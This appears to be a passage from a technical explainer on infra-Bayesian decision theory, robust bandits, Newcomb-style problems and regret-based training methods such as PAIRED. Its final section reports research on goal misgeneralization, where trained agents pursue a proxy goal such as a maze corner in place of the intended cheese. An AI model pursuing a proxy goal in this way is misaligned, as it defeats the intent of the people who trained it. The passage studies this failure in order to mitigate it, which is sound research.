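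Economists use "consequentialism" for the requirement that a choice made after news depend only on what can still happen. A maxmin agent generally has to give up either consequentialism or consistency with its plans. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* (2020) suggests that policy makers might have reason to give up consequentialism if they care how people reach a decision as well as how it turns out, as in health care. This is a weak defence of the agent with the urn, because that agent cares only about winning. A better defence is that its original bet had the highest guaranteed probability of winning, and the agent had already accounted for the possibility of this news when it chose that bet.

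Kosoy pointed out on AXRP that the update also depends on the agent's utility function and on what its policy would have done if the event hadn't happened. Two agents with different utility functions can therefore start with the same credal set, see the same evidence and end up with different infradistributions. A credal set for the urn describes what the balls might be, but the updated set also includes the value of prizes the agent can no longer win. To calculate that value, the agent needs to know what it would have done in situations that never arose, so updating doesn't completely remove the need to plan for them.

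Agents that use minimax regret can also update consistently, and *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* proposes rules for them. In the urn example, such an agent needs only the scale, because both bets pay the same on yellow, so neither has any regret there and the offset is zero. After scaling, the largest regrets are the same as before the news, so the agent stays with black whatever a yellow ball would have paid. In problems where the agent would have had some regret in the cases that the news ruled out, it also needs an offset.

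### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner in May 2026. It handles only problems that have a finite number of outcomes and in which the agent's situation doesn't change from round to round. The agent stores just the corner points of its infradistribution, because a worst case can always be found at one of them, and updating never adds new corners. Each round, the agent calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a fixed list, including randomised ones. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value and updates its infradistribution.

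In their first experiment, Aryal and colleagues checked the software by giving an infra-Bayesian agent and an ordinary Bayesian agent the same prior over success rates for two slot-machine arms. The infra-Bayesian agent had a single affine measure, so there was nothing to take a minimum over. In four environments, the two agents had exactly the same regret and chose each arm with the same probability.

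In the second experiment, the agent knows only that the success rate is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The rates can change every round, and an adversary might be setting them. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first arm. If the rates are 0.7 and 0.4, its regret is 0.3 a round. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first arm is better has a regret of 0.5 a round if the rates are 0.3 and 0.8.

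This comparison is weak evidence against Bayesian agents in general, because the Bayesian agents in the experiment were each certain of one extreme pair of rates. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed rates would also play the second arm. They argue more narrowly that the intervals alone don't determine which prior a Bayesian should use, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent can use the intervals directly.

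An agent using minimax regret would also choose the second arm if it had to pick one, because its largest regret would be 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the first. But if it can randomise, it plays the first arm with probability 3/8, which reduces its largest expected regret to 3/16 (about 0.19) a round, provided that the rates don't depend on the result of the randomisation. This also lowers its guaranteed reward from 0.4 to about 0.36. The maxmin agent gains nothing by randomising, because the same pair of rates, 0.3 and 0.4, is the worst case for both arms.

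The infra-Bayesian agent never switches arms, even if the first arm has given higher rewards for thousands of rounds. Aryal and colleagues call this correct, since an adversary could be making the first arm look good so that it can lower the arm's reward rate once the agent switches. They are right if the agent has no grounds for any other hypothesis. But a designer could add the hypothesis that each arm's reward rate is fixed, and the agent could then learn from past rewards. The agent does learn in another of their experiments, where one arm may cause a catastrophic loss.

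### Newcomb's problem

The third experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take just an opaque box ("one-boxing") or both that box and a transparent one ("two-boxing"). The transparent box contains $1. A predictor guesses the agent's choice in advance, and the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise.

If the predictor is right with probability α, one-boxing pays $10α on average. Two-boxing pays $10(1 − α) + $1 on average, because the agent gets the $10 only when the predictor is wrong. One-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, for example, one-boxing pays $9 on average and two-boxing pays $2. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the better policy at every accuracy that Aryal and colleagues tested.

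Causal decision theory, which considers only what an act causes, recommends two-boxing however accurate the predictor is, because the agent can't change what is already in the box. The agent in the experiment doesn't always two-box, but maxmin isn't the reason. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the fact that the prediction depends on its policy. Each policy then leads to a single known distribution of outcomes, so its worst-case expected utility is the same as its ordinary expected utility. Any agent that compared the expected utility of whole policies under the same model would make the same choices.

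### Hypotheses about predictors

Maxmin matters more when the agent has to represent the predictor for itself. In reinforcement learning, a hypothesis normally specifies what the agent will observe after each act. It can't directly represent the fact that something in the environment has predicted the agent's policy. On AXRP, Kosoy described a way round this. The agent treats the prediction as something it knows nothing about, so its credal set allows every possible prediction. It then assumes that it will receive infinite utility if its behaviour ever contradicts the prediction.

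The assumption sounds absurd, but a reliable predictor never gives the agent a chance to disprove it. Because a wrong prediction would lead to infinite utility, it can never be the worst case. The agent therefore plans as though the prediction will match whatever it does. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 in the transparent box and $1 million or nothing in the opaque one, the payoffs are:

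| Policy | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces the infinite utility with missing probability. The state of the environment includes the predicted policy, and the paper leaves out the probability of any branch in which the agent contradicts the prediction. The remaining probabilities can therefore add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability of a contradiction. Outcomes are losses between 0 and 1, and the worst case is the largest expected loss. A contradiction adds nothing to the expected loss, so it can't make the worst case worse.

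### Is this just evidential decision theory?

For Newcomb's problem, this only restates evidential decision theory, which recommends the act with the highest expected utility given that the agent chooses it. An evidential decision theorist who is certain that the predictor is right also ignores wrong predictions and one-boxes. But *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works through two other problems in which the two theories disagree.

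In the first, known as XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. Given the letter, paying is proof that the house has no termites, so an agent that follows evidential decision theory pays. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. An owner whose policy is to pay receives the letter 99% of the time, and on average loses $990 in payments and $10,000 in termite damage. An owner who never pays loses only the $10,000. The infra-Bayesian agent compares these policies and refuses to pay.

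The second problem is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $100, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing.

An infra-Bayesian agent pays because its offset still includes the tails branch. After heads, the scale is 1/2. If the agent pays, the only consistent prediction is that it would pay, so the offset is half of $10,000. The value of paying is therefore ½ × (−$100) + $5,000, or $4,950. If it refuses, the only consistent prediction is that it would refuse, and both the offset and the value are zero. As in the urn example, the agent's choice depends on what didn't happen. That seemed odd there, but here it earns the agent money on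 average.

These examples show that the theory differs from evidential decision theory. Its choices in them match those of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Someone could therefore object that the designer has built in the answer by making wrong predictions infinitely good and then ignoring them. If the designer already knows that the predictor is reliable, excluding the impossible cases would give the same result.

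Kosoy answers that an agent should be able to learn that it is dealing with a predictor, instead of having to be told. On AXRP, Kosoy said that if such a game repeats and the agent's prior includes the right hypothesis, the agent will converge to the policy that was best from the start. That would be an advantage over crossing out cases by hand, but the Newcomb experiment doesn't test it because its agent has nothing to learn.

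### Where the method fails

The method fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent with that policy would get the $1 million. But in the worst case the agent considers, the predictor wrongly expects it to take both boxes and leaves the second one empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction. It can guarantee itself only the $1,000 from the first box whatever it plans to do with a full one, so it is indifferent between those plans.

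*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* identifies the condition that this problem violates, called pseudocausality. Roughly, pseudocausality means that what happens to the agent doesn't depend on what it would do in a situation with zero probability. The other problems described here satisfy this condition.

Adding noise can help. The predictor then fills the second box with a small probability even when it expects the agent to take both boxes, so each round has a chance of contradicting a wrong prediction. In a single round, the agent is still indifferent in the version with missing probability. Over many rounds, though, a wrong prediction is very unlikely to go untested. If the chance of a full box is 5% each round, for example, the probability that the agent never sees one in 100 rounds is about 0.6%. The agent's best policy is then to take only the second box when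 it is full. Kosoy described adding noise as "a little hacky" on AXRP, and was unsure whether an agent should be expected to succeed in such problems at all.

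## Which rules let an agent learn?

Kosoy claims that an infra-Bayesian agent will converge to the best policy when a game repeats. This claim requires a measure of how much the agent loses while it is still learning. Researchers call this measure regret, but they use the word for three different quantities, and an agent can have a large regret in one sense and none in another.

### Three meanings of regret

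Suppose an agent plays a two-armed slot machine for 1,000 rounds. The safe arm always pays 0.5. The agent knows only that the risky arm's success rate stays between 0.4 and 0.9 and can change every round. In fact, the rate is 0.9 in odd-numbered rounds and 0.4 in even-numbered ones. The safe arm has the higher guaranteed payoff, so a maxmin agent always plays it and earns 500.

| Kind of regret | What the agent competes with | Benchmark | Agent's regret |
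|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's regret | The best policy for someone who knew the true rates, which switches arms every round | 700 | 200 |
| Hindsight regret | The best single arm to play in every round, which is the risky one | 650 | 150 |
| Robust regret | The best guarantee available to someone who knew only the true hypothesis | 500 | 0 |

Minimax regret uses Savage's version of regret. Hindsight regret is common in the study of bandits, which are repeated choices between arms whose payoffs the agent has to learn. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) uses robust regret and calls it a "weaker notion". Robust regret can't exceed hindsight regret on average, because the fixed choices used to calculate hindsight regret include always playing the arm with the best guarantee.

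A maxmin agent can still have robust regret if it doesn't know which of several hypotheses is true. The target under each hypothesis is the best guarantee the agent could get if it knew that hypothesis was true, and robust regret is how far the agent falls short of the target for the true one. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that the risky arm's rate stays between 0.6 and 0.9. If that is true, the best guarantee is 600, and an agent that keeps playing the safe arm has a robust regret of 100.

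Researchers usually look for a bound on robust regret that holds under every hypothesis. The policy with the lowest such bound is a minimax-regret choice in which each column is a whole hypothesis. Choosing this way uses maxmin within each hypothesis and minimax regret between them. For example, the file-deleting agent has a "routine" hypothesis, under which the best guarantee is 7, and an "open" one, under which it is 0. The largest robust regret is 20 for proceeding, 1.7 for checking and 7 for refusing, so the agent checks.

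An infra-Bayesian agent instead takes its worst case under each hypothesis and maximises the prior-weighted average, but it gets a similar guarantee. If some policy has low robust regret under every hypothesis, the agent's average robust regret is at least as low. Its robust regret under a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.01 is at most 100 times that average. If the average robust regret per round shrinks to zero, so does the robust regret per round under every hypothesis with a positive prior.

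The target also rises when the world is better than the worst case. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since each describes only part of the world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an agent with low robust regret earns at least about as much as the highest guarantee among the true hypotheses. If the risky arm's rate is always 0.8, both hypotheses above are true, and the agent has to earn about 600 rather than 500. A maxmin agent that can learn is therefore only as pessimistic as the true hypothesis with the highest guarantee requires.

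### Robust bandits

Kosoy's 2024 thesis studied a repeated game that researchers now call a robust bandit. An adversary first picks the true hypothesis from a class that the learner knows. Each round then has three steps:

1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The adversary picks any distribution over outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that arm. It can take everything that has happened so far into account.
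3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives the corresponding reward.

The learner succeeds if its robust regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that its average loss per round approaches zero. The Bayesian agent with the wrong slot-machine models fails this test because it loses 0.1 per round forever.

One of Kosoy's examples is a simplified city in which people from one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema. Each route crosses a third road at its own set of traffic lights. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are unknown constants. The split between beach and cinema can change for any reason, including the timing of the lights. Each day the learner sets the timings to reduce drivers' total waiting time. In the worst case, everyone takes the route with the longer wait, so timing both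 junctions alike gives the best guarantee. The learner still has to learn the two averages, because they determine how long each light should stay green.

Hindsight regret would be hard to control here because it compares the learner with timings it never tried, and a small change in timing might send everyone to the other route. Standard methods avoid this problem by assuming that the reward varies regularly from arm to arm, whereas a robust bandit requires this only of the limits on the adversary.

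Kosoy proved that a learner can keep robust regret to order √T when each hypothesis consists of suitable linear equations, such as "beach and cinema trips add up to this average". Inequalities can be much harder to learn, and many natural safety assumptions are inequalities, such as "the hazard rate is at most 10%". In one family of problems with D-dimensional outcomes, robust regret can grow at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is √T when D = 5 and T^0.8 when D = 11. The difficulty disappears if there are only a few arms, because an algorithm that keeps hindsight regret low then keeps robust regret low too.

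Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to episodic reinforcement learning, where an agent takes many steps before starting again. Hindsight regret is particularly unsuitable there, because in one family of problems they cite, it must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. An agent can keep robust regret to order √T, times a factor that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, acts and steps.

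The general algorithm makes forecasts by simulating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that bets against the market whenever the market's forecast is outside the hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. When the forecast contradicts a true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor profits on average, but its wealth can't exceed the fixed total. This limits the market's total error to roughly the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

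Another bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and the true reward is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, but an agent that relied on this forecast would keep expecting too much from the arm. The extra bettor corrects the overestimate.

Appel and Kosoy also give a test for whether learning is possible, based on a coefficient that measures how much regret an agent must risk in a round while its forecasts are too imprecise to tell the remaining hypotheses apart. If the coefficient shrinks as some power of the forecasting error, and total forecasting error grows slowly enough, the agent can learn with robust regret of order T^p for some p below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve such a bound. The test covers only how much data the agent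 needs, and their algorithm may need an impractical amount of computation.

### Learning with limited computation

Kosoy and Pathak looked for learners that run in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem and the number of rounds. They study a linear case in which arms and outcomes are points in balls, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. Their first learner works as follows:

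1. It divides the T rounds into blocks of n rounds and plays one arm throughout each block.
2. It treats each arm and average outcome together as a single point. The true hypothesis restricts these points to a flat subspace that the learner doesn't know. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, initially very small, that represents what it has seen of this subspace.
3. For each arm, it considers only average outcomes inside the ellipsoid. If an arm has none, the learner plays that arm to find out more. Otherwise, it plays the arm with the best worst case among those outcomes.
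4. At the end of the block, it averages the outcomes it saw. If the average is outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

An agent that applied maxmin to every hypothesis at once would start with a wide set of possibilities and might never try anything risky. This learner starts with a narrow set and widens it only after a surprising outcome. It therefore expects too much from each arm at first, so it tries arms that might be good. It never has to learn about bad outcomes that the adversary could produce but doesn't.

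If a block's average is inside the ellipsoid, the arm's reward was about what the learner expected, with an error of about 1/√n per round from random noise, so the whole block loses about √n. If the average is outside, the block could lose about n, but the learner then stretches the ellipsoid, which increases its volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n such blocks. Total regret is of order n log n + T/√n, which is about T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, when n is about T^(2/3).

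The second learner reduces this to order √T. Over a million rounds, that is a reduction from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner allows outcomes outside the ellipsoid instead of ignoring them, but with a penalty that grows with their distance from the ellipsoid's centre, much as an agent with multiplier preferences penalises distributions that differ from its model. It also updates the average after every round and ends the block as soon as the evidence against the ellipsoid is strong enough. Kosoy and Pathak report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement when they gave it their notes.

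No learner can achieve worst-case regret below order √T. When the equations fix each arm's average reward exactly, the problem is an ordinary linear bandit, and researchers had already proved this limit for linear bandits.

Small changes to the linear case make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance unless P = NP. This happens if the set of average outcomes is a simplex instead of a ball, as it is when each outcome is one of a list of categories. It also happens if the arms form a polytope with many faces, or if the equations are slightly more complex. In all these cases, finding the maxmin arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis, so these results are a problem for any use of maxmin, including learning. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

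NP-hardness describes a problem's hardest instances, so an agent might still do well on typical ones. But the efficient learner handles only a narrow class of environments, far simpler than those that would make an AI's world model wrong in practice.

### Learnability as a test of decision rules

Kosoy has suggested that learnability could help decide which rule an agent should use. Each policy and hypothesis together determine a credal set over possible results, and a decision rule is any continuous way of scoring such sets. A class of hypotheses is learnable under a rule if an agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true can get close to the best possible score under every hypothesis in the class, and can get closer as it gives more weight to the distant future.

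Maxmin passes this test for some natural classes, such as the class of environments with finitely many states where credal sets describe what each act can lead to and the agent can always get from any state to any other. Hurwicz's rule, which mixes the worst and best cases, also passes, whatever weight it gives to each. Rules under which a larger credal set never scores lower seem to pass too, but they treat nature as if it were trying to help the agent, and Kosoy doesn't find them very interesting.

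Adding two maxmin scores together can fail. Suppose a slot machine pays in gold and silver tokens, and the agent adds the worst-case number of gold tokens to the worst-case number of silver ones. Arm A always pays one gold token and arm B always pays one silver token, but the agent has two hypotheses:

- **Hypothesis 1:** arm A always pays one gold token, and arm B can pay anything from nothing to one token of each kind.
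- **Hypothesis 2:** arm B always pays one silver token, and arm A can pay anything from nothing to one token of each kind.

Under hypothesis 1 the best policy is always to play A, and under hypothesis 2 it is always to play B. Each guarantees a score of 1 a round. Suppose the learner plays A in a share q of the rounds on the real machine. Under hypothesis 1, its worst case for gold is at most q, because the real machine is one of the possibilities, and its worst case for silver is zero. Its score is therefore at most q. Under hypothesis 2, the same reasoning gives at most 1 − q. The two shortfalls from the best score add to at least 1, so at least one of them is half a token or more a round. More data can't help because both hypotheses are true.

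An ordinary maxmin agent that counted total tokens would not have this problem, because either arm gives one token a round. The failure could matter for an AI that serves two people and tries to protect both by adding up their separate worst cases.

Kosoy leaves open whether any other continuous rules are learnable, and nobody appears to have published an answer. Other learnable rules could lead to useful generalisations of infra-Bayesianism. If there are none, that would be a new kind of argument for maxmin, since the classic axioms for decision rules don't involve learning. It wouldn't favour maxmin over Hurwicz's rule, though, because both are learnable.

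No one appears to have put minimax regret through this test either, and it doesn't fit the test in its current form. The test requires a policy's score to depend only on the credal set of results that the policy leads to, but regret also depends on what other policies would have achieved. The exponential lower bound that Appel and Kosoy cite suggests that a version of minimax regret based on hindsight would do badly in environments with many steps, but this is weak evidence about Savage's version, which has a different benchmark.

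### An agent whose caution fades

Robust bandits require at least one true hypothesis, although it can leave a lot unspecified. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, instead considers an agent whose models may all be false, and lets its caution depend on how well they have predicted so far. The agent updates a prior over its models by Bayes' rule. It values each act by its average score under multiplier preferences. The new part is a rule for setting the penalty λ:

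- λ = c ÷ (average gap in log-likelihood per round).

The gap is the log-likelihood of the data under the best-fitting distribution in a much wider class, minus the log-likelihood under the best of the agent's own models. The designer chooses c. A large gap makes λ small, which makes the agent cautious.

This would help the agent in the original slot-machine example, where the safe arm pays 0.7 and the two models give the risky arm a success rate of 0.3 or 0.8. If the true rate is 0.6, the gap levels off at about 0.105 and, with c = 0.02, λ levels off at about 0.19. An agent that has settled on the 0.8 model prefers the safe arm whenever λ is below about 0.96, so it now plays the safe arm, which is the better one. If the true rate is 0.8, the gap shrinks to zero, λ grows without limit and the agent plays the risky arm. An agent with λ fixed at 0.19 would stay with the safe arm.

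Lanzani proves that in many problems, with a suitable c, the agent's long-run average payoff is no worse than the amount it could have guaranteed whatever the outcomes, and the agent matches the best act if one of the models is nearly correct. Both results hold to within any chosen margin. Ordinary expected-utility maximisation can earn less than the guaranteed amount, and always using maxmin over the models can fall short of the best act even when one of the models is nearly correct. However, the right c depends on the problem.

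The rule also responds to the size of the misfit but not to its direction. If the risky arm's true rate is 0.95, the misfit from the 0.8 model is about 0.094, and λ settles at about 0.21. The agent then plays the safe arm because the risky arm is better than its models predicted, and it gives up 0.25 a round.

What a misspecified agent does in the long run depends on how strongly it reacts to the gap:

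- If its concern grows in proportion to the average gap, as in the formula, it ends up with multiplier preferences and a stable λ.
- If it reacts much less strongly, it ends up maximising expected utility under its best-fitting models, like the Bayesian agent that keeps playing the wrong arm.
- If it reacts much more strongly, for example by dividing the total gap by √t instead of t after t rounds, it ends up using maxmin over every distribution that its models don't rule out as impossible. For the slot machine, this includes every success rate from 0 to 1.

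These results apply only if the agent's behaviour settles down, and it may not. In one of Lanzani's examples, a central bank follows a cautious policy. Its models explain the effects well, so it worries less that they are wrong and tries a more aggressive policy. The models explain the effects of that policy badly, so the bank becomes cautious again, and the cycle repeats.

The guarantee also excludes bandit problems in which the agent learns about an arm only by playing it, unless the agent is patient enough to experiment. The guarantee applies to the slot machine because the agent sees the risky arm's results every round. Lanzani assumes that each act's true outcome probabilities never change, whereas the adversary in a robust bandit can change them every round. After years of good predictions, an agent using the formula could have little caution left when conditions change.

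### Mistakes that can't be undone

All these guarantees allow the agent to make mistakes while it learns. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example where the agent cannot recover from a mistake. In one environment, going left on the first move leads to Heaven, where the agent does as well as possible forever, and going right leads to Hell, where it does as badly as possible forever. In another environment, the directions are reversed. The agent has no evidence before it moves, so no policy has low regret in both. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected regret of half the maximum in each environment, however long the agent lives.

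Bandits avoid such traps because the same arms are available every round. In the reinforcement-learning version, the agent restarts after each episode, and Kosoy's learnable environments let it return from any state. Neither classical learning theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good general account of what to do when an action might be irreversible.

A low regret bound would mean that the file-deleting agent's average loss per job eventually becomes small, but it would not protect the records the agent destroys while learning which jobs are hazardous. Such bounds also grow with the range of possible rewards. If one deletion could bankrupt the company, the agent might need far more jobs than it will ever see before the bound guaranteed a small average loss.

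## What happens when agents are trained with each rule?

An agent that learns in a simulation can make mistakes without lasting harm. The designer chooses which simulated situations the agent practises on, and that choice can determine which decision rule the trained agent follows. In experiments so far, training aimed at minimax regret has produced more capable agents than training aimed at maxmin, which has sometimes taught agents almost nothing. Agents trained for minimax regret have also been more likely to pursue the intended goal than agents that practised on random situations. But this training requires an estimate of regret, and with a poor estimate it can do worse than random practice.

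### How the choice of levels fixes the rule

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general method. The designer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Filling in those features gives a level, which corresponds to a model, or one column in a payoff table. The agent practises on one level after another, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase its return, the total reward it earns on a level. The decision rule comes entirely from how the training process picks the levels, so the agent never calculates a worst case or a regret.

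For example, suppose the file-deleting agent practises on simulated jobs and can't tell which are hazardous. If training continues until neither the agent nor the adversary that picks the jobs can gain by changing its strategy, the results are:

| How training picks the jobs | Rule | Share of hazardous jobs | What the agent learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed, even mix | Expected utility | 1/2 | Check |
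| Lowest return for the agent | Maxmin | Between 6/7 and 1 | Refuse |
| Highest regret for the agent | Minimax regret | 4/23 | Proceed 13% of the time, otherwise check |

In the last two rows, the adversary's mix of jobs is the least favourable prior for that rule. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy. Training doesn't always reach one, so the table shows the intended result of each method, which may differ from the actual result. The term "minimax adversary" can also mislead, because it commonly means an adversary that minimises the agent's return, and the matching decision rule is maxmin. *COvolve* (2026), in which language models write both the policies and the environments, uses the term this way.

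### PAIRED

To calculate regret on a level, the adversary needs to know the best achievable return there, which usually nobody does. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. It has three players:

- The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to train.
- The antagonist is another agent that plays the same levels.
- The adversary builds the levels.

Both agents attempt each level several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The training process rewards the adversary and the antagonist for raising this number and the protagonist for lowering it. The estimated regret is zero for an unsolvable level, because both agents fail, and about zero for a level that both solve easily. Since agents earn more for finishing quickly, the adversary does best with the easiest level that the antagonist can solve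 and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder levels.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy minimises its largest regret if the three players reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly play a best response to the protagonist. If those two don't coordinate, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is bad at the task.

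Their other main theorem is that minimax regret chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. It has three conditions:

- Every reward counts as either a success or a failure, and the worst success pays more than the best failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the range of rewards within either class.
- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

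In the proof, the policy in the third condition succeeds on every solvable level, and every policy fails on the unsolvable ones. In both cases, the first policy's regret is less than that gap, so its largest regret is too. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least the gap there, so it can't minimize the largest regret.

Dennis and colleagues use two payoff tables to show that the other rules lack this property. In both, a reward from 75 to 100 is a success and a reward from −1 to 0 is a failure. Maxmin fails on the first:

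| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Maxmin chooses A to avoid losing 1 on a level that no policy can solve, and so it fails on level 1 as well. Expected utility fails on the second:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
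| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

Only policy A always succeeds. But the expected rewards of policies B to F average 80 whatever probabilities the levels have, so at least one of them has a higher expected reward than A.

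The second table supports minimax regret only if the agent can't randomise. An agent that picks one of B to F at random has an expected reward of 80 on every level, so its largest expected regret is 20, compared with 25 for A. An agent using minimax regret would therefore choose the random mixture, which fails one time in five. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an agent that randomises between success and failure can have an expected reward that counts as neither. If A's reward were above 80, an agent using minimax regret would choose A even if it could randomise, but so would an agent that gave every level the same probability.

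In their maze experiment, Dennis and colleagues had the adversary place the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid. They then tested the trained agents on new mazes designed by people. On the two hardest mazes, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of attempts, respectively. Agents trained against an adversary that minimised their return succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels never solved either maze.

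In the second experiment, an adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Dennis and colleagues limited the adversary's strength at first, then raised it in stages until it matched the robot's. At full strength, the return-minimising adversary made the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. The regret-maximising adversary kept the task solvable, and the robot it trained coped better with changes in mass and friction.

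### Training for the intended goal

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a proxy goal that coincided with the true goal in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the example of a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore cheese placed elsewhere.

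A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a set amount C. Training on non-distinguishing levels doesn't favor the true goal over the proxy. The danger of learning the proxy goal is greatest when distinguishing levels are rare in training but common in deployment.

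Theorem 1 is about agents that maximise their average return on a fixed mix of training levels, where returns are between 0 and 1. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, some policy pursues the proxy goal everywhere but is still within ε of the best average return in training. This is because it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. With a share of 0.1%, for example, it loses at most 0.001 on average, which training might never correct. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.45 on average in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy could pass training, but doesn't establish how likely an agent is to learn it.

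Theorem 2 shows that if a policy approximately achieves minimax regret, with its largest expected regret within ε of the smallest possible, then its average return is within ε of the best for every mix of levels in the specified space. This is because the agent can see which level it is on, so a single policy can be optimal on all of them, with zero regret. A policy whose largest regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only policies that approximately minimise their largest regret have this guarantee.

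The two theorems allow the same error ε, but meeting it is much harder under minimax regret. A policy can average within 0.001 of the best by doing well on common levels, but to keep its largest regret to 0.001 it has to do well on every level. Theorem 2's conclusion therefore depends on training coming close to its target, which only experiments can test.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three tasks, all in small mazes:

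| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed by random training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | Many keys and few chests | About 10% |

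They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.00001 to 0.1, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the share at which agents trained on random levels stopped misgeneralizing. Below that share, these agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal on distinguishing levels, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn.

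The minimax regret agents were trained with two methods that keep a store of levels with high estimated regret for the agent to practise on. Prioritised level replay fills the store from randomly generated levels. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels. With both methods, agents usually practised on far more distinguishing levels than they did with random sampling. In Cheese in the Corner, every version was robust at a share of 1%, and some were robust at much lower shares. ACCEL with exact regrets did well on all three tasks at every share above zero.

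In Cheese on a Dish, 1.5 billion steps of random training didn't prevent misgeneralization at low shares as well as 200 million steps of most of the regret-based methods. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run for the same number of training steps, because they also played levels just to estimate regret.

The results also depend on how the agent's input represents the task. In Cheese on a Dish, the input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed each position once, random training was fairly robust even at low shares. Making the dish more prominent harmed random training much more than regret-based training.

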